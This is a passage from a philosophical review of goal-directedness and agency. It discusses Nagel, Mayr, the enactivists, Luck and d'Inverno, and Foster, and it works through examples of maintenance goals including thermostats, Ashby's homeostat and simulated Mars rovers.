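The marble is a problem even for the test. Its behaviour is plastic because it rolls to the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and persistent because it comes back after someone flicks it. A pendulum in a gust of wind and almost anything else that settles into an equilibrium are similar. Nagel conceded that if all these count, then nearly every process is goal-directed and the concept is superfluous.

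He tried to exclude them by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by controlling its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. In the bowl, by contrast, the marble's position fixes the force that pushes it back.

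It isn't obvious which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries five readings of the requirement and argues that all of them fail.

The simplest reading is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an idealised marble or pendulum, but not a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Most real pendulums would also pass, because things like air resistance affect them. Perhaps the system needs two independent forces that restore it to its goal, as the kidneys and muscles restore the level of water in the blood. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two such forces, gravity and magnetism. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the animal, because its kidneys and muscles each respond to the water in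 the blood and not to each other.

The other two readings compare the forces that disturb the system with the forces that restore it. If these forces have to be independent, the marble is excluded, but so is every working goal-directed system, because such a system matches its correction to the disturbance. Nagel's final version therefore makes an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. The governor passes because the balance disappears when someone takes the governor apart. Bedau replies that the marble then passes too, because its balance disappears when someone smashes the bowl.

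Bedau seems to be right that the independence condition doesn't exclude the marble, because the marble's balance and the governor's both depend on laws together with a particular structure. Nagel could say that the laws of motion, not the bowl, fix the force on the marble. But they do so only because the bowl is curved, just as they fix the spread of the governor's arms only because someone has connected the governor to the engine.

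Another possible repair is to require negative feedback. Tugby thinks a ball in a bowl clearly isn't a feedback mechanism, but this depends on how we describe feedback. Taylor restated it as control in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose what it is doing. The slope of the bowl opposes a marble rolling up it, so only the word "indirectly" could exclude the marble. The governor registers the engine's speed in one part and adjusts the steam with another, while in the bowl nothing registers the marble's position apart from the slope that pushes it. Requiring a separate sensor would exclude the marble, and is probably the best repair available. But that requirement concerns what is inside the system, and the persistence and plasticity test was supposed to need only the system's behaviour.

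The 1943 classification excluded the marble at the first question because the marble doesn't supply its own energy. But Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950 and allowed passive things, such as a compass needle, to be purposeful. Restoring the restriction would also exclude the gliding bird.

Bedau concludes, more radically, that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. He points out that a defective system can be persistent and plastic in pursuing the wrong state. On the behavioural criterion, a sick animal whose organs held its blood steadily at the wrong concentration would have that concentration as its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues' norm condition is meant to prevent this result. Nagel wondered whether the line between goal-directed systems and others had an objective basis. In a passage that Suppes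 quotes, he recalls that before Newton people thought falling bodies and rising smoke had goals too.

### Steering by a field

Some people accept that the marble has a goal to a very small degree. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea take this view of a rock falling down a well. They keep persistence and plasticity as the signs of goal-directedness and ask what a system needs to show them. They answer that the system has to be inside something larger that guides it, a view they call field theory.

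The main example is the dung beetle. Once it has its ball of dung, a beetle leaves the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal the ball. It climbs over stones, pushes through grass, and walks across an experimenter's hand. After each detour, it uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to get back on course. In a 2013 experiment, researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view overhead, and the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

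Babcock and McShea argue that a mechanism inside the beetle couldn't do this alone. A fixed sequence of steps would fail at the first stone, and a built-in map would mislead the beetle wherever it didn't match the ground. The light is available wherever the beetle wanders. The beetle's eyes, brain and legs are all necessary, but they need light from the sky to work out which way the beetle is facing. Similarly, chemical gradients much larger than any single cell guide the cells in an embryo to their places, and back again if they stray.

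A field in this sense is any larger physical structure that surrounds a thing and directs it, without having intentions. Gravity directs the rock to the bottom of the well and directs the marble in the same way, so field theory does not rule out either as goal-directed.

The shield experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light gives the beetle its goal. Polarised light works like a compass, which is just as useful for walking towards a dung pile as for walking away from it. Which direction a beetle keeps to, and why it leaves at all, must depend at least partly on the beetle. Field theory therefore explains persistence better than it explains why the system persists in one thing and not another.

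### Agency as internal control

If rocks have goals, then goals can't distinguish agents from other systems. Babcock and McShea think agents are the goal-directed systems in which much of the guidance is internal. They define agency as "control of the self by the self", where A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B.

Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a rip current whatever she does and the other swimming away from some noisy children. Both are goal-directed according to field theory, since a field directs each of them away from the shore. But in the second swimmer, the wish for peace and quiet directs the parts of the brain that control movement, and these direct the muscles. Babcock and McShea suggest that such a wish might be a large pattern of neural activity with those parts of the brain nested inside it. If so,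 the guiding field and the things it guides are all parts of her, and she is directing herself. This is more speculative than the case of the beetle, because nobody can block a wish with a shield to test its effect.

Control in this sense differs from causation. Someone who throws dice causes them to land as they do, but doesn't control which numbers come up. Babcock and McShea use the distinction to argue that agency is compatible with determinism, since a fully determined system can still control its own parts.

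Agency then comes in degrees, depending on how many levels of control a system contains and how many such hierarchies it has side by side. A rock has almost no agency, while a bacterium has some because it controls its flagellum. A beetle has one system for following light and presumably others for avoiding obstacles and finding mates, and a human has far more. The system needn't be alive. Babcock and McShea count a hurricane as an agent to some degree because its overall rotation directs the eye and the eye wall within it.

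The oddest consequence is that, according to Babcock and McShea, a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient, where nothing external is guiding it, than inside one. In a gradient, the bacterium swims for longer when the concentration is rising, and so drifts towards the food. Barandiaran and colleagues use this as their clear case of an agent. Without a gradient, the bacterium keeps swimming and tumbling but makes no progress in any particular direction, and Babcock and McShea add that it will eventually starve. A beetle with its eyes covered likewise gains agency as it loses its way. They regard this as a virtue of the theory because organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, not the maximum.

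This makes agency depend on how little the surroundings guide a system, and so shares a weakness with Juel and colleagues' measure, which gave higher scores to animats with poor senses. A sailor with a compass doesn't seem to be less of an agent than one who is lost. The problem may come from defining control so broadly. Changes in a rip current reliably change a swimmer's path, and changes in the light reliably change a beetle's, so both count as external control. But the current overpowers the swimmer, while the beetle uses the light to do something it was already trying to do. Babcock and McShea can reply that much more of the causal chain lies inside the beetle, which gives it more agency than the swept-away swimmer, but the covered beetle would still count as more of an agent than the one that can see.

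Babcock and McShea's theory also requires a way to tell what is inside a system. An external field reduces the system's agency and an internal one increases it, so moving the boundary changes how much agency the theory assigns. They accept this for social insects. For many behaviours, they think the agent may be the colony, with each ant mainly a part of it.

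## Does a programmed goal belong to the agent?

A torpedo homing in on a ship passes the tests for goal-directed behaviour, but the goal of sinking the ship came from the navy. A bacterium swimming towards sugar also passes them, though no designer gave it that goal. Disturbing a system and watching its response can therefore show that it has a goal without showing whose goal it is. Some writers hold that a goal belongs to a system if something inside the system steers it towards that goal, regardless of how that thing got there, while others hold that a designer's goal remains the designer's, however well the machine pursues it.

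### Teleonomy and programs

Biologists in the early twentieth century were wary of talking about purposes, because explaining behaviour by its end seemed to make a future event cause a present one. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He proposed the word "teleonomic" for anything directed towards an end, which let biologists call the turtle's journey end-directed without claiming that the end had caused it.

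In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr restricted the word "teleonomic" to systems that run on "a program of coded information". Pittendrigh had used the word to describe behaviour, and Mayr made it also explain the behaviour. A turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs because of a program that was in her before she set out, so nothing in the future has to cause her behaviour. In a 1974 essay, Mayr gave the example of a wood thrush that flies south in autumn. Saying that the thrush migrates and thereby escapes the cold and the lack of food leaves out why it migrates. On Mayr's reading, saying that it migrates in order to escape them adds that a program governs the flight.

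Mayr defined a program as information, coded or otherwise arranged in advance, that controls a process and leads it towards a given end. He contrasted processes controlled by a program with "teleomatic" ones, which reach an end through physical law alone. A falling stone stops when it hits the ground, and hot iron cools to room temperature, but neither has a program. The marble in the bowl seems to be teleomatic too, so Mayr appears to have a way of excluding it that Nagel's behavioural conditions lacked.

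Mayr also distinguished closed programs, which are complete in an animal's DNA, from open programs, which take in information during its life. A gosling's genes give it the general goal of following something, but what it follows depends on what it sees soon after hatching, and some goslings end up following a person.

These programs can all arise without a programmer. Turtles that laid their eggs in suitable places left more offspring, so natural selection preserved whatever produced that behaviour. Mayr insisted that evolution itself has no goal, even though it produces organisms that do. He also wanted his definition to cover machines, and suggested that the simplest program might be the weight inside a loaded die, which makes the die tend to land on a chosen number. For Mayr, then, behaviour can be goal-directed whether its program evolved or was designed.

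### Is a program enough?

Nagel's counterexample to Mayr was the knee jerk, which has a program but no persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the reflex doesn't produce a kick in another way.

Mayr could reply that the wiring behind the knee jerk is a program only if it leads towards an end. Perhaps it does, since the same reflex helps people stay upright when a knee starts to buckle, and people stay upright in many ways. But if we have to know the end before we can tell whether a prearranged structure is a program, then the program can't be what makes the process goal-directed. Nagel therefore seems to be right that Mayr's program doesn't work as a definition, although it could still explain how a process like the turtle's reaches its goal.

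The loaded die causes a different problem. It tumbles and comes to rest under gravity, just as a stone does, and its weight counts as a program only because a cheat put it there to get sixes. A die that landed on six just as often because of an air bubble from a manufacturing fault would be teleomatic, although nobody could tell the two apart by throwing them. Similarly, the marble's bowl would count as a program if a potter had shaped it to bring marbles to the centre. Mayr's contrast therefore depends partly on a structure's history, and not only on what it does now.

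Biologists often use history in this way to explain what an organ is for, and there is nothing wrong with doing so. But the history of the loaded die leads back to the cheat, and only the cheat has any interest in sixes. Containing a program therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make the program's goal the agent's own.

Franklin and Graesser reach a similar conclusion to Mayr's without relying on codes or history, because they count built-in drives as an agent's own agenda. A good argument for this is that animals don't choose their basic drives any more than machines do. A bacterium, for example, inherits its attraction to sugar. If goals from outside could never be a system's own, bacteria would have no goals of their own, and perhaps people wouldn't either. Anyone who wants to exclude the thermostat but keep the bacterium needs a difference other than where the goal came from.

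### Having something at stake

Enactivists, who try to explain minds from how living bodies maintain themselves, think the difference lies in what happens to the system if it fails. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, which *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) illustrates with a living cell. Reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together so that they can continue. The cell therefore has to keep working to exist.

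The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished two kinds of identity. People give a clock its identity by deciding which parts count as the clock, because they want to tell the time. An organism owns its identity, because its own activity keeps it distinct from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues add that identity can't always be given by an observer. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

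They make a parallel argument about goals. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and if it does, the reactions that constitute it run down. There is therefore something that it ought to do for the sake of its own continued existence, whatever anybody watching would like it to do. Their full definition has two main parts:

- The system is a network of processes. Each of them depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down if something isolated it from the rest.
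- The system changes its coupling with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes.

The second part is necessary because a system can produce itself without doing anything that looks like action. Stapleton and Froese point out that a cell could stay still if its surroundings supplied everything it needed, as they do for some bacteria that live inside other organisms. Such a cell survives until conditions change, and then it falls apart. An agent also needs what Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of Barandiaran's co-authors, calls adaptivity. It has to detect that it is heading for breakdown and act to prevent it, for example by swimming away.

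*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how sugars and amino acids normally attract bacteria, but repel them at concentrations high enough to upset the cell's acidity or its balance of water and salts. The bacterium therefore seems to pursue what it needs, not sugar as such. This fits the enactive account well, but it doesn't rule out Mayr's, since a program with one rule for moderate concentrations and another for high ones would produce the same behaviour.

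A designed system has no needs of this kind. According to Stapleton and Froese, a robot would go on existing whatever it did, and an outside observer decides whether its movements count as a success. They think the same is true of artificially evolved systems. The animats that Juel and colleagues evolved to catch falling blocks would therefore fail the test. An animat that misses too many blocks leaves no descendants, but nothing in the animat itself deteriorates. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed.

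Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. They allow that habits, or patterns of brain activity, might sustain themselves much as metabolism does, and they encourage people to look for artificial systems that do the same.

### The turtle's eggs

Pittendrigh's turtle is a difficult case for the enactive definition. Her nesting is as clear an example of goal-directed behaviour as any in biology, but coming ashore uses energy and exposes her to predators, and the eggs do nothing to maintain the processes that keep her alive.

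Barandiaran and colleagues define a system as an agent for a particular coupling with its environment, so even if the turtle is an agent when she looks for food, she may not be one when she nests. To count her nesting, they could appeal to something else in her that sustains itself, such as a habit, but a turtle nesting for the first time has no such habit. Mayr's account covers even the first nesting, since the turtle already has a program for it. She has that program because her ancestors' nesting left descendants, whether or not nesting does her any good.

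Reflexes cause another difficulty. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a part of the body that regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, regardless of what the rest of the body is doing, is like an external constraint on the organism. If so, a closed program could be as foreign to the turtle as a designer's instructions are to a robot, even though it is in her cells. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that they don't know what to make of a reflex that is useful to an organism but runs independently of the rest of it. The disagreement with Mayr therefore extends beyond machines, because some of the evolved programs he had in mind might also fail the enactive test.

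Another example from Horibe and Suzuki shows how hard it is to settle this by looking at bacteria. When its surroundings get warmer, *E. coli* turns down the genes it uses for respiration, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. If the relationship reverses, so that warmth precedes a rise in oxygen, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki infer that the rule comes from the bacterium's own organisation, because the laws of physics would not change in this way. But Mayr could cite the same result as an example of an evolved program, because a bacterium inherits the rule from its ancestors and selection revises it over many generations.

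Horibe and Suzuki contrast organisms, whose goals arise from their own regulation, with artificial systems, whose objectives people assign. They grant that artificial systems can organise themselves, and give the example of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The network learns which features of the data to keep without anyone specifying them, but people decided that it should minimise the error in its reconstructions.

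Critics can also ask whether enactivists assume what they set out to prove. In a 2024 review of three essays on agency in nature, Moss discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha, who compared four concepts of an agent with biologists' reasons for using the word. Okasha thought that none of the four captured autonomy, which intuitively distinguishes organisms from other flexible, goal-directed systems. Moss replies that it is circular to look for the meaning of agency after assuming that agency is whatever makes organisms special. He also observes that people who treat norms as an irreducible part of organisms have not finished reconciling those norms with a scientific picture of nature.

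The enactive argument explains why success matters to a system more convincingly than it explains which goals the system has. It explains why running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium in a way that a cold room isn't bad for a thermostat, but it doesn't explain why the turtle is on the beach.

### Given goals and generated goals

One can also accept that a machine has goals and still deny that it is autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, do this with a hierarchy in which each level adds something to the one before:

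- An entity is a collection of attributes, such as being red or heavy.
- An object is an entity that can also do things.
- An agent is an object that also has goals, or to which someone can ascribe them.
- An autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations, from which it generates goals.

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, which the framework represents as a set of attributes. A motivation is a desire or preference that leads to goals but is not itself a goal. Greed, for example, might lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

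Luck and d'Inverno set an extremely low threshold for being an agent. A teacup is an agent while it holds someone's tea, or while that person uses it upside down as a paperweight. When it stands on a table and serves nobody's purpose, it is only an object. In their café example, a waiter may see a half-full cup either as storing a customer's tea or as something to clear away. They admit that calling a cup an agent is counterintuitive, but they do it because they take seriously the everyday meaning of "agent" as one who acts for another, which Franklin and Graesser had set aside in favour of the broader meaning.

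The other example is a robot that fits tyres to cars. Without a power supply it is an object, which can do little more than weigh things down. With power and the goal of fitting tyres, it becomes an agent. To be autonomous it also needs motivations, such as achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It then fits tyres until its battery runs low, when it replaces that goal with recharging. If it might overheat, it generates the goal of pausing for a while.

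The framework is written in Z, a formal language for specifying software. An agent's choice of actions is a function of its goals, what it perceives (View), and the environment:

agentact : ℙ Goal → View → Env → Actions

For an autonomous agent, the function has one more argument:

act : ℙ Motivation → ℙ Goal → View → Env → Actions

Here ℙ Goal means a set of goals. A non-autonomous agent keeps the same goals for as long as it exists, so if someone gives the cup or the robot a new purpose, it counts as a new agent. Luck and d'Inverno argue that some agents must be autonomous, because a chain in which every agent gets its goals from another agent would never end.

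This gives a sensible answer for the torpedo, which has a goal that the navy gave it. It is less clear whether motivations make the tyre-fitting robot's goals its own. The framework leaves open where motivations come from, and somebody presumably installed the robot's "hunger". Enactivists could therefore say that the robot's goals still come from its designer, only less directly. The robot stops when its battery is flat, but it doesn't decay as a starving bacterium does, and someone can recharge it a year later.

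The distinction between motivations and goals also depends on how much detail a model includes, as Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge. If a model has an attribute for "having more money than anyone else", something very like greed becomes a goal. Whether a system is autonomous could then depend on how someone chose to describe the world. The distinction is still useful in practice, since a robot that can drop one goal for another when its situation changes behaves differently from one that can't.

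### Two recent ways of drawing the line

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, side with the enactivists and propose separate words for what they see as real and apparent agency. "Agential" systems produce and maintain themselves and are fully autonomous. At present, arguably only organisms qualify. "Agentic" systems appear to pursue goals autonomously, as software built around language models often does. "Non-agentic" tools follow instructions or a fixed algorithm without giving this impression.

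The word "agentic" is useful because it doesn't imply that such software has goals of its own. But "agential" describes how a system is organised, while "agentic" describes how it strikes people, so the same program could become agentic when its makers gave it a name and a chattier interface.

A newer definition, from computer science, gives much less weight to where goals come from. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as a computational entity with the components (G, Π, M, E). G is a specification of its goal, Π is a "policy generator" that works out at runtime what to do, M is its memory, and E is the set of actions and observations available to it. A robot that follows a predefined trajectory is not an agent under this definition, because someone specified its course of action in advance. The definition also excludes a program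 that keeps a group of computers in a required state by following corrective steps its developers wrote beforehand.

Foster summarises the idea as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". This almost reverses Mayr's view that a program makes behaviour goal-directed, since Foster doesn't count a system as an agent if its program fixes its behaviour in advance. But they mean different things by "program". Mayr's open programs leave much for experience to fill in, so some of them might count as policy generators.

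Under this definition, a person can supply the agent's goal. Foster adds that most deployed agents act on someone else's authority, so they are also agents in the sense that an estate agent is. The definition depends on whether the system works out the steps for itself, which is a matter of degree. Foster's scale runs from fixed procedures, through policies with adjustable settings and planners that search for a plan, to open-ended policy generators. The scale measures how much of a system's behaviour is undecided until it runs, since even the language model inside a modern agent is a fixed function while running.

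### A bacterium, a thermostat and a chess program

Most of the verdicts in this table are inferences from the definitions, since few of these writers discuss all three cases.

| View | Bacterium | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayr | goal-directed, through an evolved program | goal-directed, if its dial and wiring count as a program | goal-directed, through a designed program |
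| Franklin and Graesser | agent with its own agenda | agent with its own agenda | agent while it plays a game, but not if it analyses one position and stops |
| Barandiaran and colleagues; Stapleton and Froese | agent with its own norms | not an agent | not an agent |
| Luck and d'Inverno | agent, and autonomous if its needs count as motivations | agent with a given goal | agent with a given goal |
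| Gardner and Baulin | agential | non-agentic | agentic or non-agentic, depending on the impression it gives |
| Foster | outside the definition, which covers only computational entities | not an agent, because its responses are fixed | probably not an agent |

The chess program comes closest to being an agent in Foster's sense when it finds a move nobody has played before. But its designers have already specified what the pieces are, how they move, and what counts as winning. Foster treats search within such a complete model as classical planning, and thinks an agent also has to find out, as it acts, which facts matter and what its actions will do.

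The enactive verdict on the chess program seems the most secure, because losing a game does the program no harm. That could change if someone connected the computer to a power supply that stays on only while the program keeps winning. The program and the power supply would then depend on each other to keep running, and good moves would help sustain both. On a literal reading, this arrangement would come close to satisfying both parts of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Enactivists could object that the stake isn't real because a person set up the connection and could remove it. But this objection is about where the stake came from, and if origin alone could disqualify a stake, the bacterium's would also be in doubt, because its appetite for sugar came from natural selection.

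## How does keeping a value differ from reaching a goal?

A chess program reaches its goal when it wins the game, but a bacterium has to keep feeding for as long as it lives. Programmers of software agents treat these as two kinds of goal. An achievement goal is to bring about some state, and the agent drops the goal once it has done so. A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true, or to keep a variable at a value or within a range, so meeting the condition once doesn't complete the goal. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover, for which doing an experiment on a rock is an achievement goal and keeping enough charge in the battery to return to base is a maintenance goal.

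### "Eventually" and "always"

Temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with change over time, has a symbol for each kind of goal. Let p be a condition, and let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the successive states of the world.

- ◇p, or "eventually p", is true if p holds in at least one of these states.
- □p, or "always p", is true if p holds in all of them.

Once an agent has made ◇p ("p is true at some point") true, it can stop, because nothing that happens later can make it false. A single failure makes □p ("p is always true") false for good, but if the series of states has no end, no number of successes can prove it true. A deadline removes this difference, since someone who has to keep a battery charged until Friday has succeeded or failed by Friday.

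Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* that □p is too strict, because maintaining something usually means putting it right after it has gone wrong. A weaker formula is □◇p, or "always eventually p", which is true if p always holds again at some point after it fails. They think this is often too strict as well. A customer service clerk who has to keep an inbox empty may answer messages at every opportunity and still never empty it, because new messages arrive too fast. □◇p is then false, although most people would say the clerk was maintaining the inbox properly. These formulas describe only the series of states, not whether the agent or the environment caused each change, so they can't distinguish an overwhelmed clerk from one who never tries.

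Baral and colleagues propose a condition called k-maintainability, which an agent meets if it can make p true within k steps whenever the environment does not interfere for that long. If the inbox holds at most 20 messages and the clerk answers one per step, the clerk can maintain an empty inbox with k = 20, but not with k = 5. This standard is fairer, but applying it requires first listing the agent's possible actions separately from the environment's.

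### A thermostat in numbers

Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and a room loses heat at a rate of 0.1 times the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures per hour. A heater adds 4 °C per hour, and a thermostat switches it on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. If T is the temperature of the room, and h is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, then

dT/dt = 4h − 0.1(T − 5)

While the heater is off, the temperature difference between the room and the outside shrinks from 16 degrees to 14, which takes 10 × ln(16/14), or about 1.34 hours. While the heater is on, the room warms towards 45 °C, where it would lose heat as fast as the heater supplied it. The difference from 45 °C shrinks from 26 degrees to 24, which takes 10 × ln(26/24), or about 0.80 hours. A full cycle therefore lasts about 2.14 hours, and the heater runs for 37.5% of it. The cycle repeats about 11 times a day for as long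 as conditions stay the same.

If the temperature outside falls to −5 °C, the two times swap. The room cools in 0.80 hours and takes 1.34 hours to warm up, so the heater runs for 62.5% of the time. The room still stays between 19 °C and 21 °C because the heater runs more to offset the cold. At −25 °C, the heater can't warm the room above 15 °C, so it runs continuously and the thermostat fails to keep the room in that range.

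The formula that fits the thermostat depends on how precisely we specify the value. If p is "the room is between 19 °C and 21 °C", □p is true from the moment the room first warms up. If p is "the room is at exactly 20 °C", □p is false but □◇p is true, since the temperature passes through 20 °C twice in each cycle.

### Levels and totals

The thermostat sustains a value in the sense of holding a variable at a certain level. But people also speak of an agent pursuing value over time when they mean that it tries to accumulate as much of something as possible. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns from numerical rewards, and its aim is usually to maximise a sum such as

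V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

These two aims can lead to different actions. Suppose one plan provides 5 units of food on each of four days, and another provides nothing for three days and then 30 units on the fourth. An agent that has to get at least 3 units every day will choose the first plan. An agent that maximises the simple total will choose the second, because 30 is more than 20. If the agent instead maximises a discounted total, with a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first plan wins again, by about 9.4 to 3.75, but only because the 30 units come late, not because the agent has a daily minimum. Maximising a total lets good days make up for bad ones, which doesn't help an animal that would starve by the third day.

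We can turn a level into a total by deducting one point for every hour that a room spends outside its range. The best possible score is then zero, which the agent gets only if the room stays within its range throughout. But maximizing this score still differs from making □p true when the agent can't avoid some failures. One bad hour gives a better score than ten, whereas □p is false in both cases. An agent that cared only about □p would have no reason to repair anything after its first failure.

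### Homeostasis and Ashby's second loop

Living bodies keep many variables within limits. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this "homeostasis" in the 1920s. The human body stays near 37 °C by sweating, shivering and changing how much blood flows to the skin. Brustoloni's definition of an agent required action in the real world. He had a class of "regulation agents" that respond to each input as it arrives and neither plan nor learn. Franklin and Graesser think he probably had thermostats and homeostasis in mind.

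W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and cyberneticist, wanted to explain how an animal could learn to regulate itself. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he used the term "essential variables" for those that must stay within limits for the animal to survive, such as its temperature and blood sugar. In his example, a kitten near a fire may at first go too close or stay too far away, but later it finds a comfortable distance and moves when the fire grows or dies down.

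Ashby explained this with two feedback loops. The first lets the kitten respond to its surroundings from moment to moment. The second acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits, and it keeps changing how the kitten responds until the variable is back within them. Ashby called a system with both loops "ultrastable".

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show that this could work. It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle whose position affected the others. When a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen using random numbers. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and the machine kept changing settings until it found one that kept all four needles near the centre. It could recover this way even if Ashby reversed one of its connections.

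An ordinary thermostat has only the first loop. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it turns the heater on when the room is too warm, a warm room will heat up towards 45 °C and the thermostat won't stop it. An ultrastable thermostat would try other settings until the temperature came down. There is therefore a stronger case for saying that it pursues a temperature, since it can replace a response that isn't working. But the homeostat didn't choose its own limits, and it searched at random, which becomes impractically slow as the number of variables grows.

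### Powers and the control of perception

William T. Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that a control system controls what it perceives. On this account, a thermostat controls the temperature it senses, although engineers usually describe it as controlling the temperature of the room. Powers argued that people and animals also act to bring a perception to a reference level and keep it there.

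In a simple version of his model, v is the perceived value, r is the reference level, a is the action's effect and d is the effect of a disturbance:

v = a + d

a = G(r − v)

G is how strongly the system responds to an error. Solving the two equations gives v = (Gr + d)/(1 + G). If r is 0, d is 10 and G is 99, the action contributes −9.9, which is almost equal and opposite to the disturbance, so the perceived value rises only from 0 to 0.1.

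A driver who keeps a car in its lane on a windy day behaves this way. The steering wheel moves with every gust, but the driver's view of the lane stays much the same. Someone who recorded only the wind and the steering might conclude that the driver was reacting to gusts, and miss what the driver was trying to keep constant. To find out what a system is controlling, Powers proposed guessing a variable, disturbing it, and checking whether it changes much less than it would if nothing opposed the disturbance. This version of the persistence test also helps to identify the goal.

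If someone holds a candle near the thermostat's sensor, the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. By Powers's test, the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, and the warm room was the householder's goal.

Powers also fitted achievement goals into his theory. When someone lifts a glass, a higher-level system changes the reference level for the hand's position, and a lower-level system moves the hand to match. This explanation works well for the glass but less well for a snake's strike, which the snake doesn't correct. Winning at chess is also a poor fit, because a player doesn't have to hold any obvious quantity steady and may give up a strong position on the way to checkmate.

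### Repair and prevention

Many agent programmers use the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for pursuing them. Harland and colleagues write a maintenance goal for such an agent as maintain(c, m, S, F). Once the context c is true, the agent maintains the condition m until either the "success condition" S or the failure condition F becomes true. S only marks the point at which the goal has served its purpose, so the agent hasn't accomplished anything in particular when S becomes true.

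Between c becoming true and the goal ending, the agent mostly monitors m, and it can respond to trouble in two ways:

- If the agent believes that m is false, it adopts a recovery goal of making m true again. The rover recharges because its battery is low.
- If m is true but the agent predicts that it will become false, it adopts a preventive goal. The rover cuts back its activity so that the battery won't run low.

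An agent that only restores a condition after it fails is reactive, while one that acts to prevent the failure is proactive. In *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Duff, Thangarajah and Harland (2014) include both a recovery goal and a preventive goal in their definition of a maintenance goal, and Harland and colleagues add that both must be achievement goals. Similarly, each spell of a thermostat's heating aims at 21 °C and ends there. The overall goal is one of maintenance because the thermostat keeps checking the temperature afterwards.

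A maintenance goal can also prevent the agent from acting. If a trip to a distant rock would leave the rover without enough charge to get home, Harland and colleagues think it would be rational to suspend or abandon the trip.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, compared the reactive and proactive approaches in a simulation where a rover had to visit between 1 and 15 random places on a 20 by 20 grid. Each move used one unit of charge, the battery held 40, and the rover could recharge at a depot in the centre. The reactive rovers had to keep more than 20 units of charge, while the proactive ones had to keep more than they needed to return to the depot from their current position.

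Wu and colleagues ran each kind of rover with two planning methods. One was a 2006 method by Duff and colleagues, and the other was a tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing the next action. Every rover reached all its destinations, so Wu and colleagues compared how much charge the rovers used, averaged over 100 runs.

| | 2006 method | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
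| Reactive | most charge | second least |
| Proactive | second most | least |

The proactive rovers used less charge than the reactive ones with both planners. The choice of planner seems to have mattered more, though, since even the reactive tree search did better than the proactive version of the older planner. Wu and colleagues explain that the tree search could also combine steps that served several goals at once.

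Part of the proactive advantage may also come from the different conditions. The depot is about 20 moves from the farthest corner of the grid, so a reserve of 20 is right for that corner and excessive almost everywhere else. Under the older reactive method, a rover three moves from the depot with 20 units left had to go back and recharge even if its next destination was beside it. Wu and colleagues could reasonably reply that a rover needs this large reserve because it can't predict how much charge it will use, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from acting early and how much from having a less cautious limit. White (2017) reports a similar advantage in a logistics simulation for agents that adjust their plans in advance over agents that replan after a failure, although those agents were maintaining their plans rather than a value.

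### Does a maintenance goal explain continuing activity?

An agent with a value to maintain stays active only if something keeps disturbing that value. The thermostat's heater keeps coming on because of the leaky walls as much as the goal. In a perfectly insulated room, it would warm the air to 21 °C once and never run again. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' rover takes no further action once it has nowhere left to visit and no condition to restore, because waiting is the best way to keep things as they are. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared Ashby's homeostat to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it.

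A maintenance goal explains continuing activity only if something keeps disturbing the value. In living things something always does, because cells use energy even at rest and their parts wear out. Monitoring the value is sensing rather than acting, so it doesn't make an agent continuously active. A smoke alarm, for example, monitors the air for years without changing anything.

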